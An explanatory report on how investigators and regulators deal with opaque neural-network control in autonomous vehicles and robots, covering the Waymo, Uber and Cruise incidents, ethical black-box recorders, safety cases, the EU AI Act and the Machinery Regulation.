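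On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency will assess whether the software update was adequate and determine what caused the school bus incidents that followed it, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

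The fact that most of the incidents came after the update is weaker evidence against it than it sounds, because the period after the update was much longer. The installation ended 56 days after the first incident that Waymo linked to the fault, and the query came 354 days after that. If incidents had continued at the same daily rate, about 86% would have come after the update. If the true share were 60%, the daily rate would have fallen by about three-quarters. This rough comparison ignores school holidays, changes in the size of the fleet and changes in how carefully people looked for violations. NHTSA has kept the totals confidential, so outsiders can't do the calculation properly. But the later incidents show that either the fault described in the recall was not the only problem or the update did not completely remove it.

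So far, neither Waymo nor the regulators have attributed these violations to a neural network that nobody could understand. Another recall shows more clearly that a company can act before it has given a single cause. In June 2026, Waymo recalled software that let its cars drive at speed into construction zones on freeways. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed this to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". These two faults need different repairs. The wording may cover several incidents with different causes, or Waymo may have been unable to tell the causes apart. According to the filing published by NHTSA, Waymo had restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the root causes. It began to lift the restriction on 25 June, nine days after it started installing new software.

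### If the car had been end-to-end

All three companies' systems produced labels, positions or predicted paths that people could read. At 2.5 seconds before the Tempe crash, the log showed a "bicycle" heading up the next lane, which is clearly an error to anyone who knows where the woman was going. The log of an end-to-end car in the same situation might contain the camera images and a row of waypoints leading straight ahead. Investigators would know that the car hadn't planned to stop, but they couldn't tell from the log whether it had missed the woman, misjudged her path or given her too little weight when choosing its own path.

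They would have to experiment, for example by rerunning the network with the bicycle edited out, or with the woman standing in a crosswalk, to see whether the waypoints changed. They could also probe and patch the activations. Each of these methods has worked on some networks, mostly in simulation. No investigation as detailed as the one in Tempe seems to have been published for an end-to-end driving system, or for a factory, surgical or humanoid robot run by a trained network. Nobody therefore knows how well the methods would work on a real accident, when investigators have only one recording and must meet a deadline and deal with a company's lawyers.

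### A flight recorder for robots

Aircraft investigators have had standard recorders for decades, and in 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots, which they called an ethical black box. It would continuously record time-stamped sensor data, motor commands and relevant parts of the robot's internal state, such as its decisions. It was meant to let investigators establish how and why a robot caused an accident, including in homes, where the only witness may be the person who was hurt.

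Winfield, Jirotka and their co-authors later planned to try the recorder in staged accidents. Volunteers would play the people involved and the witnesses, and investigators would combine their statements with the recorder's data. In one scenario, an older woman who lives with an assistive robot has fallen at home. In a staged accident, unlike a real one, the organisers can choose the fault and then check whether the investigators find it. This would be a good way to compare explanation methods, for example by giving one team only the logs and another team the logs and a copy of the network. But a planted fault, such as a disabled sensor, may be much easier to find than an unwanted behaviour that a network learned in training.

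Such a recorder would have added little in Tempe, where Uber had already logged the sensor data, the labels and the predicted paths. It would help more with companies that log less or use their own formats. For a trained policy, the recorder should also store everything investigators need to rerun it exactly, including the version of the weights and any memory carried over from earlier moments. Some policies, such as π0.5, generate each movement by refining random noise. The recorder would have to store that noise too, because a rerun with different noise might produce a different movement from the one that injured someone.

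### Who holds the data and which cases get investigated

The companies supplied most of the technical evidence in these cases. Uber prepared the data summary and the playback that the NTSB used for its timeline, and Uber's chief of staff for the project and a Volvo engineer were both members of the investigation's vehicle automation group. Some dependence on companies is hard to avoid, because outsiders rarely know how to read their logs. But the NTSB published no independent rerun of Uber's software, so only Uber's own account supports the claim that the new version would have braked in time.

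The Cruise case shows how this arrangement can fail. The morning after the crash, Cruise's leaders knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. According to the law firm whose findings Cruise published, the leaders did not mention this in their first meetings with regulators, and instead played or tried to play a video that showed it. Connection problems probably prevented some officials from seeing the video properly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles maintained that it learned of the dragging only from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's permit. No method for explaining neural networks would have helped those officials, because they had not been told what the car did.

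Investigations also start from harm or visible lawbreaking, so it is hard to tell how much a suspicious detail in the log matters. Uber's classifier may have changed its labels hundreds of times a night without consequences. If so, the changing labels alone don't explain why the fatal drive ended in a death, and the lost tracking history and delayed braking deserve more attention. To find out, someone would have to examine ordinary drives as closely as the fatal one.

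Earlier accidents can be a poor guide to later failures too. Uber gave the NTSB records of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode. Another vehicle had hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and the Uber car had hit something in only two, a bent bollard and a parked car. Someone who studied all 37 records would have had little reason to expect the software to fail to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle.

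Regulators can also ask for information about uneventful driving. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. With that number, the agency could work out how often the cars failed to stop, and whether the update made failures rarer.

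## What laws and safety standards require

Investigators work after an accident, with whatever data the manufacturer kept. Legislators and standards bodies can act earlier by requiring the manufacturer to explain a robot's actions, keep records, show test results or limit what the robot may do. An opaque network makes the robot's actions hard to explain, but it interferes much less with records, tests and limits.

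### The argument that a robot is safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks one general claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For example, a driverless warehouse vehicle might carry pallets along aisles where people also walk, with a trained policy choosing its speed and steering. The manufacturer might claim that the risk of injury is acceptably low because the sensors detect people, the policy slows the vehicle down for them, and the brakes stop it in time. Engineers can support the claim about the brakes by measuring stopping distances. If a written rule controlled the speed, they could support the claim about slowing down by checking each of the rule's cases, but a trained policy has far too many cases to check this way.

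Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, list fourteen concerns that engineers should address when a car perceives the road with neural networks, including incomprehensibility. They start from a chain of causes in ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise even when no component is broken. A triggering condition, such as an unfamiliar road sign, exposes a weakness in the network, which then gives a wrong output that may make the car behave dangerously. Different weaknesses can produce the same wrong output and need different remedies, so a good safety case identifies the weaknesses. Engineers who can't understand the network have to rely on what Abrecht and colleagues call "mostly statistical tests of a black box".

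Such tests can support a fairly strong claim if there are enough of them. Suppose the warehouse vehicle has a probability p of making a dangerous mistake each time it meets a person. The chance of n meetings without a mistake is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a vehicle has a probability p of making a dangerous mistake each time it meets a person, the chance of seeing no mistakes in n independent meetings is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To show with 95% confidence that the vehicle makes fewer than one dangerous mistake per million meetings, the manufacturer needs about three million meetings without a dangerous mistake. A hundred vehicles that each meet 200 people a day would take 150 days to reach that number. A single mistake would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million meetings, and strictly speaking the count starts again whenever engineers retrain the policy.

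A large warehouse operator could manage this. A more serious difficulty is the assumption that future meetings will resemble the tested ones. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters. Nobody foresaw them when collecting many of the datasets used to train detectors, so a detector would generally classify a rider as a pedestrian. If the warehouse later gives its staff scooters, three million meetings with people on foot are weak evidence about how the vehicle will behave around riders. Two networks with equal test scores can also fail in completely different situations.

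An engineer who wrote every rule by hand might not think of scooters either, and Abrecht and colleagues treat the unpredictability of the world as a problem for any automated vehicle. But once someone proposed buying scooters, that engineer could work out from the rules how the vehicle would respond to a person moving at 20 kilometres an hour, whereas a trained policy would need new tests.

ISO 21448 partly allows for this by requiring manufacturers to show that the remaining risk from unknown situations is acceptable, and to keep monitoring vehicles after sale. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles and also relies on a structured safety argument. It is a publicly available specification, a preliminary kind of standard, and is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

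### Logs, transparency and oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Recital 72* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the "opacity and complexity" of some AI systems as the reason for requiring transparency. Three of the Act's articles are most relevant to robots that are hard to explain.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to allow "automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations and monitor the system after sale. aai-institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. An entry such as "14:03, emergency stop" records an event, but an investigator would need the sensor data to find out what caused the stop.

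Article 13 comes closest to requiring an explanation. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, a system must be transparent enough for the organisation using it "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A warehouse vehicle's output is a speed and a steering angle. A warehouse manager can interpret "0.5 metres per second, turn left" without knowing why the network produced it, so the requirement could mean that users must understand the output alone or also the reasons for it. The instructions for use must also describe the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable". A manufacturer whose robot has no such ability could reasonably argue that there is nothing to describe.

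The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires a design that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much. The article refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available", which doesn't oblige anyone to invent better ones. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a warning that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". One reason for the warning is that people can't always tell how a model reached its result.

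The duty to tell supervisors about the system's limitations may be the most useful part of Article 14, because they seem to benefit more from instruction beforehand than from information shown with each decision.

### When the duties apply, and to which robots

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, a group that includes most robots.

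However, Articles 12 to 14 will never apply directly to many of these robots. The Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own product laws, and the amendment moved machinery into the same category. The European Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those in the AI Act, and the new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The articles still apply directly to some robots, such as a surgical robot that counts as a medical device and needs an outside body to assess it.

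Even then, a manufacturer that lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk model before the duties start can keep selling identical units until it significantly changes the design. A surgical robot with a network trained in 2027 could therefore stay outside these articles for years. Much will depend on whether regulators treat retraining the network as a significant change.

### "What it is going to do and why"

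The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires explanations more plainly than any of the other laws discussed here. Some autonomous machines must, "where relevant", tell their operators in understandable terms what the machine is "going to do and why".

This requirement is in a list of ergonomic principles meant to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. A plausible explanation, such as "stopping, person ahead", could serve that purpose as well as a faithful one. The regulation has no test for telling the two apart, although a regulator could object that a false reason doesn't communicate the "why" at all. If current technology makes one of the regulation's objectives impossible to meet, the manufacturer has to come as close as it can.

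The limits on what a machine may do are much firmer. Its control system must not let it "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. A driverless vehicle must work inside a guarded zone, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk assessment. A remote supervisor must have "a complete and accurate view" of the vehicle's operation and may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position. A manufacturer can meet all these requirements with fences, scanners and simple rules, even if nobody understands the machine's neural network.

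The regulation also requires some machines to record data on "the safety related decision-making process" of their safety software, and the manufacturer must keep this data for a year. Logs of interventions and of new versions of the safety software must be kept for five years. One camera that records half a megabyte of video a second for 16 hours a day produces about 10 terabytes a year, so manufacturers will be tempted to keep only the software's conclusions, which would not be enough to rerun the network.

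Several of these duties, including the duty to give reasons and the one-year record, apply only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". It is unclear whether this includes a policy that stops learning before it leaves the factory. In a blog post, the company Cristal Standards (2025) argues that it does, because the behaviour evolved during training. The regulation's wording somewhat supports the opposite view. It requires manufacturers to assess hazards that might arise after sale as "an intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour, wording that fits a robot that keeps learning better than one with fixed weights.

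According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. The AI Act, as first adopted, classes the AI in a product as high-risk only if the product needs this kind of outside assessment. If "self-evolving" excludes fixed networks, a typical trained policy might therefore be exempt from both the present duties and those due in 2028.

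Manufacturers may also be able to avoid the duties through the way they design the robot. The 2026 amendment defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks, or whose failure endangers people. Its introduction excludes systems that serve only purposes such as convenience, efficiency or automation. If the warehouse vehicle has a separate laser scanner that cuts the power whenever anything comes too close, the manufacturer can argue that the scanner provides the safety and the trained policy merely automates the driving. This gives companies a good reason to add a simple, readable safety system to a robot with an opaque policy, which is probably an improvement. But the duty to record safety decisions would then cover the scanner and not the policy. If the vehicle injured someone the scanner had missed, investigators might have no data on why the policy drove towards that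 person.

### Cars, aircraft and a voluntary scale

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its motorway lane, requires a recorder that stores events such as the driver switching the system on, the system asking the driver to take over, and emergency manoeuvres. The recording shows whether the driver or the system was in control at the time of a crash, but not why the car acted as it did. The UN's forum for vehicle rules has since drafted a broader regulation on automated driving, in which the manufacturer's safety case is central.

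In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, asks for both usable explanations and detailed recordings, but the paper is guidance rather than law. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes certain aviation rules, so those on logging, transparency and oversight may become binding for aircraft in some form.

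The voluntary standard IEEE 7001-2021, which Winfield and colleagues described in draft, addresses explanations most directly. It defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for each audience. For users, a manual meets a low level, while higher levels require the robot to answer "why" and "what if" questions. The standard doesn't set the level a given robot needs, so a hospital buying care robots could demand level 4 for nurses and accept level 1 for visitors. Specifying levels in the contract is useful because the hospital has to decide what each group needs to know.

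### What a warehouse vehicle would need

Suppose the warehouse vehicle's policy has only 25 inputs: its own speed and 24 distance readings from a scanner. The vehicle stops in front of a worker, and the manufacturer wants to know which of three items would help it comply. A saliency map shows that the forward readings influenced the stop most. An event log contains the inputs, the command, the time and the software version. A sufficient reason, found with a verifier, shows that three forward readings of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.3 metres guarantee a stop whatever the other 22 inputs are.

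| Requirement | Saliency map | Event log | Sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell operators what the vehicle will do and why | Suggests a reason but not the next movement | No | Gives a reason for one command |
| Keep data on safety decisions for a year | No | Yes | No |
| Stay within the defined task and space | No | Reveals breaches afterwards | No |
| Let people interpret the output correctly | Only if tests show the map is faithful | Helps with past actions | Yes, if it is short |
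| Support a safety case in untested situations | Suggests what to test | No | Yes, wherever those three readings recur |

None of the three keeps the vehicle inside its permitted space or is the best way to tell workers what it is about to do. To keep the vehicle inside that space, the manufacturer needs a fence, a rule that overrides the policy, or a proof that covers every input in a range. A projector that draws the planned path on the floor would be a better way to inform workers, and it needs only the network's output.

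The event log is the most useful item for compliance, although it explains nothing by itself. An engineer can rerun the policy on the logged inputs to produce the saliency map and the sufficient reason later, but nobody can reconstruct missing inputs from a saliency map. Only the sufficient reason guarantees anything about untested situations, and it is available only because this policy is so small. If the vehicle used cameras and a vision-language-action model, the manufacturer could still produce the log and the map, but probably not the sufficient reason.

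### Whether to require explanations at all

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy can matter more than explanation. He was writing about medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, because experience and trials showed that it was effective. The argument also applies to robots. Suppose an opaque controller injures one person in every ten million encounters and the best readable controller injures three. A law that required readable controllers would cause two extra injuries per ten million encounters, which would be hard to justify to the people injured.

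John Zerilli and colleagues argued in the same year that people hold machines to a higher standard than they hold each other. A forklift driver who swerves can give a reason, but it may be a sincere guess about a mental process the driver can't observe. Employers still let people drive forklifts after a test and some supervision, without requiring an account of how their brains work. *When neuro-robots go wrong* (2023), a review of failures in robots modelled on the brain, notes that many brain processes remain unexplained even in simple animals, but still concludes that robots' failures demand an explanation.

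People's inner workings are hidden too, but employers know the usual ways people fail, such as through tiredness, haste and distraction. They also know that someone who passes a forklift test can recognise a colleague on a scooter, even though the test doesn't include one. A network that passes its tests may not. A weakness in a network can also do more harm than one driver's bad habit, because the same policy may control thousands of vehicles and injure people in many places before anyone finds the problem.

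Aspirin is a better comparison, but it works best when the robot operates in common, stable conditions. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, argue that some situations will always remain untested, because almost anything physically possible can happen on a road and nobody can test every combination. A clean record can't show how a robot will handle those situations. This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but it only weakly supports explaining single actions, because those explanations also concern things that have already happened. It better supports using proofs and limiting where the robot may go.

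Repair is a better reason to want explanations. Marko and colleagues write that after a fault appears, a company has to find the error in the data, work out which versions of the vehicle have it, and check that the repair hasn't disturbed anything else. Uber and Waymo both changed their software without publicly explaining why a learned component had gone wrong, so an explanation isn't strictly necessary. But a repair made without knowing the cause may work only in the cases that engineers tested, and Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the update.

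Liability is a less straightforward reason to require explanations, because courts can sometimes decide a case without one. If the warehouse vehicle breaks a worker's leg, a court may have to decide whether the manufacturer, the company that trained the policy or the employer who rearranged the shelves is responsible, and a faithful explanation could settle the question. But the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, allows a court to presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer then bears much of the cost of its product being hard to explain, and can decide for itself whether to invest in explaining it.

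Liability may also lead manufacturers to do more than the written requirements demand. A company that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it complies with the law, but Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* reports that none yet exist for AI under the Machinery Regulation. Until they do, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers to take account of the current state of science and technology to avoid liability. If activation patching or verification becomes routine, a company that never tried it may find that omission hard to defend in court.

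A general duty to explain every action seems premature. Few explanation methods have passed a demanding test of faithfulness on a working robot, so companies would probably comply by generating fluent reasons that nobody could check. It would be more useful to require manufacturers to keep everything needed to rerun a decision that injured someone, and anyone who offers an explanation as evidence to report how they tested it. Marko and colleagues want safety arguments to be "understandable and verifiable by a third party", and access to the data and the network would make that possible. The Machinery Regulation requires a one-year record, but "exclusively" to show a national authority that the machine complies with the regulation, so this provision gives an injured worker no right to see it.
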